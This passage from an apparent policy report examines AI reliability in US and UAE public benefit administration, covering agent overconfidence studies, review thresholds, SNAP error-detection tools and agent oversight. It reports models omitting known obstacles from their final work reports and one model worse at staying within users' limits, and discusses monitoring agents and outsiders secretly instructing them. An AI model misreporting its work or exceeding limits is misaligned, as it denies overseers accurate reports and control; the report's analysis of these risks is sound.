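Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved in customer service but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A vendor can therefore truthfully report better calibration even if the model's confidence scores don't help anyone find its errors.

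### Agents that overestimate their own success

Agents that carry out whole tasks tend to be far too optimistic about whether they succeeded. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 software repairs each. A fresh agent built on the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
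|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The scores were also poor at distinguishing successful repairs from failed ones, with discrimination between 51% and 58%. An office that accepted every repair with a high score and checked the rest would have accepted most of the failures.

Research on other models has found similar problems. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) compares small models with leading ones on computing tasks. Every model overestimated its chance of success before it started, by 13 to 15 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 to 41 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. An agency that picks a small model to save money may therefore get worse answers and less reliable warning of errors. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) is somewhat more encouraging. All the models overestimated their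 success on 1,140 short programming tasks, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve, and overconfidence seemed to be falling in successive Claude models.

All of this evidence comes from programming and similar computer work, so the figures for benefit cases may differ. Programmers can run a repair and see whether it passes its tests. Benefit offices lack this advantage, because an eligibility system will accept a monthly income that is twice the true figure.

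Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the repair was correct. The share of failed repairs that received a score of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed repairs than on successful ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. For GPT, it fell by the same amount on both, so the new scores were no better at identifying failures. Getting a second opinion from another company's model also seemed unlikely to help. When all three models predicted the outcome before work began, they agreed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

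Better training may help agents signal their errors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches what later happens. In simulated text environments, this made a small agent's confidence a usable early warning of failure without reducing its success. But the agent learned to predict which tasks it would fail, not which attempts at a given task would fail. In a benefit office, such a score might mark applications from self-employed people as difficult, but it would not reveal that the agent had misread the kind of ordinary payslip it usually reads correctly.

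### What referral to a person can achieve

With selective answering, the tool handles cases above a chosen confidence threshold and refers the rest to a person. The error rate left afterwards is:

error rate left = (W − C + h × R) / N

Here N is the number of cases, W is the number the tool gets wrong, R is the number it refers, C is the number of wrong answers among those referrals, and h is the share of referred cases that the person gets wrong.

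In the example of 1,000 answers with 230 errors, the tool might refer 300 cases to someone who always decides correctly. If its signal is useless, 23% of the referred cases will be wrong, the same rate as in the rest, so the reviewer corrects 69 errors and 161 remain. If the signal catches 150 errors, as with the tool that marked 300 answers at 70%, only 80 remain. Staff do the same amount of work either way. A manager who reports that people review 30% of cases has therefore not shown that the review removes many errors.

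Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get 10% of the 300 referred cases wrong, they add 30 errors, for totals of 110 with the good signal and 191 with the weaker one. If they did no better than the unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles, who got 51% of their hard questions wrong, they would add 153 errors. The total would then be 233 even with the good signal, slightly more than the tool makes alone. Referral reduces errors only if the reviewer gets fewer of the referred cases wrong than the tool did.

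The 80 remaining errors are all among the 700 answers given with 95% confidence. A worker who relied on one of those answers has a strong excuse, because the office had in effect told staff not to check them. Whoever set the threshold chose how many such errors to accept in return for fewer reviews.

### Different answers to the same case

An agent can also get a case right on one run and wrong on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and turned off the setting that varies a model's output where possible, but consistency was still low across all the models. They scored consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its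 meaning.

The problem persists in more recent models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of analysts' work correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It failed at least once on each of the other 37.5%. One of the tasks is to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport.

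A worker normally sees only one run per case, so two families with identical payslips could receive different decisions without either file looking unusual. An agency can reveal possible errors by running every case several times and referring cases with conflicting results for review. This multiplies the computing cost and doesn't detect errors that recur on every run, such as the use of an outdated rule.

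### How one error travels through twenty steps

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to prepare a case and gets each one right 98% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all 20 steps succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About 332 of every 1,000 cases would contain at least one mistake. For 95% of cases to be free of mistakes, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

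Errors are probably not independent in practice. If they all fell in the same difficult files, only 20 files in 1,000 would be affected, and if no file had more than one error, 400 would be. An agent may also correct an earlier mistake. An accuracy of 98% per step can therefore produce very different results for applicants, and an agency has to test whole cases to find out what results to expect.

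An early mistake is also hard to see in the final result. If the agent misreads the mother's payslip, it can still compare the wrong income with the right limit and draft an otherwise accurate notice of denial. The eligibility worker may then trust the result more because every later step is correct. Errors in amounts are common even without this effect. In the airline simulation, Rabanser and colleagues saw wrong charges and refunds more often than any other rule violation.

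Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether confidence falls while a task is going wrong, which would let an agency stop the agent early. They asked for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Confidence fell in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, but it fell about as much on tasks that later succeeded as on those that failed.

### Final reports that leave out a blocked step

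Sometimes an agent encounters a clear problem but leaves it out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. According to the safety report that accompanied the release, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

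OpenAI had met a similar problem shortly before. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company dropped a release planned for October after tests showed that the model was worse at staying within users' limits and less reliable when explaining what it had done. A vendor can therefore detect misleading reports before release and withhold a model because of them.

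In a benefit office, the mother might upload two payslips, one of which the agent cannot open. The agent estimates her income from the other and reports that it has checked her income. Her employer may have cut her hours in the period covered by the unopened payslip, which would change her benefit. The worker cannot tell that the agent missed a payslip, but the software that runs the agent can record the failed attempt to open it. If nobody arranged for that record to reach the worker, the fault lies in the design of the system.

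An agency could do as OpenAI did and instruct the agent to list everything it could not do, which would probably reduce omissions but not end them. It could also have the surrounding software hold any case with an unread document until a person has looked at it. Baum and colleagues recommend this kind of stop condition, which works even when the agent's own report is wrong.

### What an agency could have known before deployment

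An agency looking for a ready-made test of agents in public administration would have found very little. For *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues reviewed 1,304 papers, most of which they sorted with a language model. They looked for benchmarks with realistic tasks that were specific to the public sector and depended on one another, as the steps of a real case do. The results also had to include accuracy, cost and fairness between groups of people.

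Of 518 agent benchmarks, 308 had realistic tasks. Of these, 94 also linked the tasks into a process, and 8 of the 94 concerned the public sector, in fields such as courts, climate finance and logistics. None met every criterion. The intermediate counts are approximate, because the model and the researchers often disagreed about which benchmarks followed a process, and the model was stricter about what counts as public sector. The finding that no benchmark met every criterion is more certain, because only one of the 518 reported both cost and fairness.

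Public Benefits Bench, which appeared later, fills part of this gap. It covers a public programme and reports cost, but it scores separate conversations and does not follow a case from intake to notice. It also does not compare results between groups of applicants, so an agency could not use it to learn whether a model serves older clients worse than younger ones, for example.

The lack of a suitable benchmark only partly excuses an agency head, because much of the general risk was public. Kaddour and colleagues had described agents' overconfidence by February 2026. In June, Vals AI told state agencies that no general-purpose model performed well enough to be trusted with SNAP guidance. By November, OpenAI had disclosed the omissions in its own models' reports. An agency head who introduced a general-purpose model for SNAP advice after June without further tests could not fairly claim that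 frequent errors were unforeseeable. An eligibility worker still has an excuse, because none of these publications could reveal a wrong income in a particular file.

The agency could reply that its own tool is better than the models in the ranking because it searches internal manuals. This is a reasonable defence if the agency has tested the tool. Most offices have thousands of closed cases, and each of the problems described above has a fairly simple test:

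| Problem | Test on closed cases |
|---|---|
| Fluent wrong answers | Compare the tool's answers with confirmed decisions, topic by topic |
| Confidence scores that do not single out errors | Count how many errors fall among the cases marked as uncertain |
| Different answers to the same case | Run each case five times, then again with reworded instructions |
| Errors carried forward | Score the finished case as well as each step |
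| Omitted obstacles | Remove a payslip and see whether the final report mentions it |

Someone has to check the old decisions first, because some of them will be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 tasks in their airline test because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Including the faulty tasks made agents look more overconfident than they were.

A test with too few cases can also miss errors. If an agency runs 300 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. This figure comes from a common statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of cases to get the upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, an office that decides 50,000 cases a year would make errors in the cases of 500 families. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it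 moves from a pilot to full use, and that these levels be stricter when people review less of its work. An official who approves such a minimum can later be asked to justify it.

Test results apply only to the model version that the agency tested. The ten-point difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol on SNAP questions shows how much results can change when a vendor moves to a newer model. If the agency approves the change without repeating its tests, the official who approved it should answer for errors that those tests would have found. If the vendor changes the model without telling the agency, the vendor should answer for those errors instead.

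## AI that reads benefit cases in Michigan, Florida and Nevada

Agencies can also use AI to check the work of their own staff. Michigan and Nevada have software that looks for errors in SNAP cases, and Florida hired a company for similar work in September 2026. An eligibility worker can check a warning against the case file, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers had to judge a chatbot's answer from memory. But the worker still has to recognise a false warning. A new federal penalty also makes some mistakes cost the state much more than others.

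### Michigan's case reader

In March 2026, David Knezek, chief operating officer of the Michigan Department of Health and Human Services, told a state Senate subcommittee that the department had begun using an "AI case reading tool". According to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the tool helps employees go through a case line by line before the state pays. Previously, staff could review only a small number of cases by hand. The department also has an older tool that reads documents such as payslips and enters the figures, which a person can then verify.

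The case reader is called the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA. According to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, it combines AI with fixed rules to look for possible errors or inconsistencies before a case is approved. It uses Vertex AI, a Google platform on which customers build and run AI models, so the model that reads the cases cannot be identified from the platform's name.

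When the tool finds a discrepancy, it flags the case for staff. Department spokesperson Erin Stover told States Newsroom that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions. Suppose a worker records the mother's two-week payslip as a full month's pay and is about to grant her too much. The tool could flag the mismatch, and the worker could correct the amount before any money reaches her card. This would help her as well as the state, because states typically recover overpayments by reducing later benefits, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*.

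If a worker mistakenly records double an applicant's income and denies the application, the tool may not help. Officials say it reads cases before the state approves them or sends out money. If it reads only cases heading for approval, it will never find a wrongful denial.

Knezek told the senators that the department had done 17,500 reads in three months, more than a person or team could do in a year. He said the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 reads. Both figures appear in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, and the second works out to about $100 per read. Blake attributes the $150,000 to all 17,500 reads, which would be less than $9 per read.

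Each flag marks a potential error that someone still has to confirm, and these figures leave out how many flags were wrong, how often staff overrode a flag, and how many payments arrived late because of one. A low override rate by itself could mean either that the tool is accurate or that staff have stopped checking. To find out which, the department would have to give a sample of flagged cases to reviewers who cannot see the flags. It would also need them to review a sample of unflagged cases to learn what the tool misses.

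### Why the payment error rate matters so much

States have a large financial reason to buy such tools. The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 makes states with high payment error rates pay a share. Overpayments and underpayments both raise the rate.

The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees SNAP, reported a national payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, equal to $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). Overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points and underpayments for 1.33, according to CBPP (2026), a research institute that studies policy for low-income families.

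States calculate the rate from a monthly sample of households that receive benefits, and federal reviewers re-examine some of the same cases. For the 2026 fiscal year they ignore errors of $58 or less unless the household was ineligible, under USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). From October 2027, in most cases, the rate will determine what a state pays:

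| Payment error rate | State's share of SNAP benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

Michigan's SNAP payment error rate was 9.89% in 2025. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* puts the possible cost to the state at $300 million in the 2028 fiscal year. If a 10% share costs $300 million, a 15% share would cost about $450 million, so an increase of 0.11 percentage points in the error rate could add $150 million. Michigan is spending $37.5 million to lower its rate, which is modest by comparison.

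The rate does not measure fraud, since most payment errors are unintentional and come from complicated rules, changing work hours or agency mistakes. Knezek told the senators that the tool could target cases likely to contain payment errors, but also that it could target those "most likely for fraud". A worker who receives a flag needs to know whether it indicates a likely error or likely fraud, because a wrong income figure calls for a correction, while suspected fraud can lead to an accusation.

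### Where wrongful denials are counted

The payment error rate covers only households that receive benefits, so states review a separate sample of households whose benefits they denied, suspended or terminated. This review produces the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which covers wrong decisions, unclear or late notices and other procedural failures, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

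NCDHHS's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), a federal table on the website of North Carolina's health department, gives these rates:

| | Official rate, fiscal year 2025 | State-reported rate, October 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 46.35% | 45.36% |
| Florida | 41.90% | 51.26% |
| Nevada | 28.04% | 26.55% |
| United States | 38.34% | 36.37% |

These are not shares of families wrongly denied, although FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, reads the rate that way. In 2023 the national rate was 44.5%, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of the cases. Michigan denied 259,311 applications in 2025, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *State denied nearly 260,000 SNAP applications in Michigan last year* (2026). If 17% of those denials were wrong, that would be about 44,000 applications. This is a rough illustration, because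 the 17% is a national figure from another year and also covers benefits that states suspended or ended.

Managers can therefore find out about wrongful denials, but the state's share of benefits does not depend on them. FRAC points out that a state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero. An agency head who follows only that rate would see no sign of wrongful denials. Federal officials can demand a plan from states whose CAPER is above the national average, but in 2018 Congress ended the bonuses for good performance.

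The CAPER also misses some failures. FRAC notes that if an applicant cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper denial for a missed interview. Michigan denied 82,547 applications in 2025 because the applicant had not attended an interview within 30 days, and the total does not show how many of those applicants had tried. A family whose payment arrives two weeks late because of a false flag appears in neither rate, since it eventually received the right amount.

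### A worked example of false flags

Michigan has not published the accuracy of its flags, so the rates here are assumptions. Suppose workers are about to approve 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain an error. The tool flags 80% of the faulty cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore raises 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 53% of its 170 flags are false, even though it classifies 890 of the 1,000 cases correctly. The general formula is:

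share of flags that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

Here p is the share of cases with an error, s is the share of those cases that the tool flags, and f is the share of correct cases that it flags. The share of flags that are false rises as errors become rarer. If only 60 of the 1,000 cases contained an error, 94 of 142 flags (66%) would be false. If the tool were looking for fraud and only 10 cases involved it, 99 of 107 flags (93%) would be false. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that real fraud is so rare that programmers lack good data on it, which leads to many errors in both directions.

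The harm depends on what staff do with the 170 flags. Suppose each of the 100 errors involves a household that is not eligible for benefits, and that all households would receive the same amount.

| What staff do | Households paid | Ineligible households paid | Payment error rate | Eligible households denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every flag | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Check every flag and decide correctly | 920 | 20 | 2.2% | 0 |
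| Deny every flagged case | 830 | 20 | 2.4% | 90 |

Careful review and blanket denial produce almost the same payment error rate. Either would take a state from the most expensive bracket to paying no share of benefits, but blanket denial requires far less work and leaves 90 eligible families without food assistance. The CAPER would show the difference, since 90 of the 170 denials would be wrong, but the state would not pay a share of benefits for those errors.

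The more realistic danger is that workers ask each flagged household for more documents and some households do not send them in time, since no agency could openly deny every flagged case. If one in five of the 90 eligible households failed to reply, 18 would lose their benefits, and reviewers might find nothing wrong with the denials if the requests had followed the rules. In 2025, Michigan denied about 81,600 applications because the applicant had not provided required information.

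### Who answers for a flag

Stover's statement makes the eligibility worker responsible for each decision, but the flag changes which decisions are risky for the worker. If the worker overrides a correct flag, the state overpays, and a reviewer can see that the worker ignored a warning. If the worker accepts an incorrect flag and denies an eligible family, the payment error rate does not rise, and the worker can blame the software. A worker who wants to avoid trouble will therefore accept the flag. Green's warning that the reviewer takes the blame for the algorithm's mistakes needs a small qualification here, because much of the worker's risk comes from disagreeing with the software.

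In the example, 20 of the 830 unflagged cases also contain an error. Managers who have told staff to concentrate on flagged cases should have to justify these errors, just as whoever sets a confidence threshold is accountable for errors in the cases that score above it.

A worker's ability to spot a false flag depends largely on whether the screen shows the payslip beside the entered figure or only a message such as "income discrepancy". In July 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan asked the department whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

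That question was part of a letter with 13 requests for records, ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026). The requests include:

| Records requested | What they could help establish |
|---|---|
| Test results from before the purchase | Whether managers knew how often the tool was wrong |
| Criteria for flagging a case | Whether flags reflect SNAP rules or features of certain households |
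| Reports of false or fabricated outputs | Which failures the department already knows about |
| Error rates for applicants with limited English or unusual documents | Whether some groups receive more false flags |
| Staff procedures and training | Whether workers had a fair chance to catch a false flag |
| Audit logs and totals of grants, denials and recalculations | What happened to families after the tool read their cases |
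| Notices to applicants | Whether families could know that AI had reviewed their case |

The ACLU also asked whether the department had sought federal approval for the tool (see the section on US federal rules). Its concern about notice matters for appeals. The department tells applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", a phrase that does not mention AI. If the mother appealed a denial that began with a flag, she would not know to ask the agency for the flag or for evidence that the tool works.

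In Bovens's terms, the Senate subcommittee is a forum that can question the department, and it can recommend cutting the department's funding. In March it heard figures the department had selected. The ACLU can demand records and go to court, but it cannot discipline anyone. In its letter, it mentions Michigan's earlier automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, which wrongly accused about 40,000 people (see the section on US courts). Gilman argues that the agency's officials must ultimately be accountable and cannot excuse themselves by saying "our vendor screwed up".

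In November 2026, Proof News published Rebecca Plevin's investigation, *As Trump Overhauls Food Stamps, States Turn to AI for Help*. Marketplace, which interviewed Plevin, describes the states' systems as untested. Drawing on the investigation, Blake reports that Michigan officials had not disclosed how often MiCARA wrongly flags a case. Without that figure, legislators and the public cannot tell whether the tool's flags are about as accurate as those in the worked example or far more accurate.

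### Florida pays a company to find and correct errors

Florida's legislature set aside $4 million in its 2026 budget for AI in SNAP. Republican leaders added the money just before finalising the budget, as Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families*. The legislature gave the Department of Children and Families until 1 September to hire a vendor that could use machine learning to analyse eligibility determinations on a large scale. The vendor's tasks include "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations" and finding their causes. The department signed a contract with Executive Information Solutions on 11 September.

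"Correcting" errors could give the vendor a larger role than flagging them. The arrangement resembles Michigan's if a state employee reviews each proposed correction and makes the new decision. But if the vendor's software changes the benefit amount and an employee merely accepts the result, the state would have handed much of the decision to a company that applicants never deal with. The contract should specify who makes the correction and who explains it at a hearing.

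The department must send legislators a monthly report on error rates. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* gives averages of 14.49% through March 2026, 14.52% through April and 14.61% through May. It suggests that the state's effort to reduce errors had the opposite effect, but all those months came before the contract was signed. Each report covers a period that ended about six months earlier, so the first figures from after the signing should appear around March 2027. The vendor also had less than three weeks to affect the 2026 rate, because the federal fiscal year ended on 30 September.

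Florida's incentives are stranger than Michigan's because lowering its error rate could make it pay sooner. Its official rate for 2025 was 12.97%, which could require it to pay 15% of benefits, or up to $1 billion. But the law delays payment for states with rates above about 13.3%. According to WLRN, if Florida's final rate for 2026 exceeds that level, the state will owe nothing towards benefits until the 2030 fiscal year. A reduction from 14.6% to 12% could therefore remove the delay. Florida's position may change again, because a federal court ruled in September that states had too little time to implement the new rules, and USDA has since allowed them to recalculate their rates.

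Supporters of Florida's plan hoped to catch costly errors and help families sooner. Anjali Vaya, who runs a charity that serves about 700 people a day at its grocery centre, said in FOX 35 Orlando's *AI could soon audit food stamps in Florida under new multi-million-dollar proposal* that she would welcome the technology if it got people certified faster. She also asked how it would handle the individual circumstances her staff constantly encounter. In August, seven members of Congress accepted that Florida had to act on its error rate but objected to spending the money on a "relatively unproven technology".

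Wrongful denials would be hard to detect in enrolment figures. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Amanda Renteria, head of Code for America, says agencies should watch for sharp drops in eligibility, which could mean an AI system needs correction. In Florida, the number of people on SNAP had already fallen 22% in the year to July 2026, before the department signed the contract. With enrolment falling that fast for other reasons, a few thousand wrongful denials could pass unnoticed. Legislators would learn more from monthly counts of the corrections the vendor proposed, the corrections staff rejected, and the families who later won an appeal.

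### Nevada's risk scores and appeal rulings

Nevada's Division of Social Services uses software from SAS, a data analysis company, to score SNAP determinations by risk of error. SAS (2026) says staff can choose cases for review by the likelihood of an error and the amount of money at stake. The state faced a possible penalty of $52 million. Kelly Cantrelle, a deputy administrator, hoped the software and a separate check of recipients' income would bring the state's payment error rate below 6%. Nevada spent about $1 million on the system, according to Blake, and West Virginia has bought the same technology for nearly $900,000.

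A risk score tells staff more than a simple flag, but ranking cases by money can change which households they review. Suppose Nevada multiplied the chance of an error by its dollar amount. A large family with a 20% chance of a $900 error would score $180, while a person living alone with a 60% chance of a $100 error would score $60. Staff would check the large family first, although its benefits are probably correct. This is a sensible way to reduce the payment error rate, but it exposes large families to more document requests and a greater risk of losing benefits over a missed deadline.

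In the first two months, caseworkers who investigated cases identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments. Nevada also says that the software has not led to any wrongful denials or delays, a claim that Michigan has not made about its tool. To support this claim, Nevada would have to re-examine the cases of families who lost benefits after a high score, including those who never appealed. SAS reports the overpayments that staff found but gives no figure for underpayments, although both count towards the error rate and correcting an underpayment helps a family buy food.

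Nevada has turned to a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment insurance appeals. This puts AI into the step meant to correct earlier errors. If the hearing official starts from a draft, it may influence which facts seem important. The danger is greatest when the draft repeats a mistake from the agency's file, because the official may take the agreement between the two documents as confirmation.

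The argument for AI drafting is that claimants wait for money while officials write, and that an official who has heard the claimant can judge a draft better than a worker who sees only a figure on a screen. Gilman argues that the US Constitution entitles people to human review at some point. An official's signature on a draft formally meets that requirement, but the review protects the claimant only if the official would notice a wrong finding of fact. Nevada could test this by having officials record their own conclusions before they open the draft. A second official could examine the cases where the first official's conclusion differs from the draft, and the agency would learn how often the drafts are wrong.

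## Agencies that are starting to let AI agents act

A person still has to act on Michigan's flags and Nevada's risk scores and draft rulings. An AI agent can take the next step itself by writing to an applicant, changing a record or renewing a permit. Few benefit offices are known to use agents this way. MeriTalk reported that in November 2026 Amy Gleason, a senior official at the US agency that oversees Medicare and Medicaid, said its staff could use language models in a browser to compare documents but had no agents.

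Three other programmes have attracted more attention, and they are at very different stages:

| | In use | In development | Announced or under consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation, truck inspections | No agent reported | No pilot reported | Agents that ask carriers for documents |
| US Social Security Administration | A policy-search chatbot, which is not an agent | One agent that helps programmers | Wider use of agents |
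| United Arab Emirates (UAE), federal government | Agents for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support | Services that ministries are testing | A personal assistant from March 2027, and agents across half of government by 2028 |
| UAE, individual emirates | Renewal of some licences and medical appointments | Further licensing services | More automatic services |

### Taking people out of inspection work

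The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the part of the US Department of Transportation that regulates trucking, handles about 500,000 inspections a year, while there are around 7 million drivers. The agency expects that many fraudulent carriers escape its checks. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the department, argued in May 2026 that agents could speed up the work by requesting documents from carriers and doing other low-risk tasks. He saw no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", because otherwise people would always limit how much the agency could do. The department is considering the idea, according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*.

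How much people slow the work down depends on how much they check before approving it. If each inspection led to one document request and a person spent a minute approving each request, the approvals would take about 8,300 hours a year, or the time of five full-time staff. At ten minutes each, they would take about 46 staff. Removing the person therefore saves a lot of staff time only if that person was really checking, because a one-minute approval takes little time and probably catches few errors.

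Saini accepts that the government must be able to prove and explain its decisions, and he would hand over only "benign" ones to AI agents. Whether a request for documents is benign depends on what happens to someone who doesn't reply. In Michigan, a family that doesn't reply can lose its food assistance, as the denial figures showed. A benefit agency that applied Saini's argument could let the agent send the request but would need to keep it from closing the case. Other federal officials are more cautious. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said at the same conference that her office would "never take the human being out of the equation".

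### Constant testing at Social Security

Brian Peltier, the Social Security Administration's chief AI officer, said in June 2026 that agents were ready for government work as long as agencies kept testing them. He said an agent is "nondeterministic" and "can do things that you may not expect". He wants agencies to define success before they build an agent and to involve lawyers, security staff, developers and data specialists throughout. After launch, he wants staff to keep sampling the agent's work and to check for outsiders trying to secretly give it instructions.

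His example of AI already at work was much simpler. According to MeriTalk, every day frontline staff use a chatbot that searches the agency's policies and links to the relevant passage. FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy* reports that in August the agency's public inventory listed only one agent, a programming aid that it had not yet deployed. The agency was still working out how to govern the agents that Peltier had called ready. That month, the Social Security Administration's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) asked outsiders for advice on its AI strategy, including how to balance speed with accountability.

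Reviewing a random sample of cases is a sensible way to check a system that behaves unpredictably, but finding rare errors requires a large sample. If an agent processes 100,000 changes of address or income a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, 100 people are affected. A random sample of 500 cases has a 39% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.999^500). For a 95% chance, staff would have to review about 3,000 cases. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours a month, and each reviewer would need the original documents.

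Testing also achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result. Former officials told KFF Health News that Social Security introduced a telephone bot under the Trump administration that staff under President Biden had tested and found not ready. Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under Biden, described the new approach as "let's go fast and fix it later". She has a reason to prefer her own administration's judgement, and a telephone bot is not an agent that changes benefits. But if her account is right, the agency had clear evidence that the bot was not ready, and whoever approved the launch could not claim not to have known. Peltier's plan does not name anyone with the power to refuse a launch.

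### Half of the UAE government in two years

In April 2026, the UAE Cabinet announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid said that AI now "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". He added that the government would judge performance partly by speed of adoption, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026).

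The following month, the Cabinet told every ministry and federal body to form a team under its minister or head. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* says these teams will set their own targets and indicators. This puts a named leader in each organisation in charge of the change, which neither US agency has done publicly, but it does not establish who is accountable for a particular agent at any given time.

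The first four federal agents followed within days. They mostly help staff, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The customer service agent, for instance, finds information for employees dealing with the public. The more independent services belong to individual emirates, the seven states that make up the UAE. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that Abu Dhabi automatically renews certain licences and medical appointments. In Ajman, an agent completed a trade licence renewal.

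The 50% target is hard to check because officials have not published what counts towards it. The strategy the Cabinet approved on 25 November refers to models "supported by" agents across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). That wording could cover an official who uses an assistant and still makes every decision. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a UAE finance company, said the goal was achievable on such a definition, but that trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. A count can also rise quickly. Dubai's electricity and water authority said it had made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days, but 13 of them relied on the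 same system for reconciling payments.

The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%, with no published starting point. If that means 90% fewer errors, a service that now gets 10 cases in 100 wrong would have to cut that to one. Nobody can judge whether the strategy has met this target without first measuring today's errors.

### The control tower and the red line

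The UAE relies mainly on what it calls an Agent Control Tower to oversee its AI agents. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said in October that every federal agent had to connect to it. The system logs each action and each "specific thought", and both AI systems and people audit the agents, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. A central log could show what an agent did across several ministries, which no single ministry's records would.

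The record of an agent's actions is likely to be more useful than the record of its reasoning. Reed and colleagues' warning about plausible but untrue explanations also applies to auditors, who may read a sensible explanation and miss a wrong action. Auditing agents may also overlook the same errors as the agents they audit, especially if both run on the same model.

Al Olama also described limits on where agents may work. The government mapped its services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, but that the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. According to Gulf News, he called any effect an agent has on a person's livelihood "a red line". Taken literally, that would keep agents out of decisions on food assistance or unemployment pay.

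In the United Arab Emirates, it already looks unclear which decisions will stay with officials. From March 2027, people there are to use a personal assistant called Mira, which will start with work permits, passports, health care and education, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). A person who cannot renew a work permit may lose their livelihood. Mira might only gather the papers and leave the decision to an official, but the government has not said publicly where Mira's role ends. Even if an official decides, a wrong date on a form could lead to someone losing the permit.

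It is also unclear who accepts responsibility. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that the institution that deployed the agent is responsible if something harms a citizen. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes nearly the same words to Mark-Alexandre Doumba, a minister from Gabon who sat on the same panel, so the statement is weak evidence of UAE policy. The evidence on what users can do is firmer. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a government guide issued in August tells designers to obtain a person's approval before the agent acts, hand difficult cases to an employee, and let people object or make corrections.

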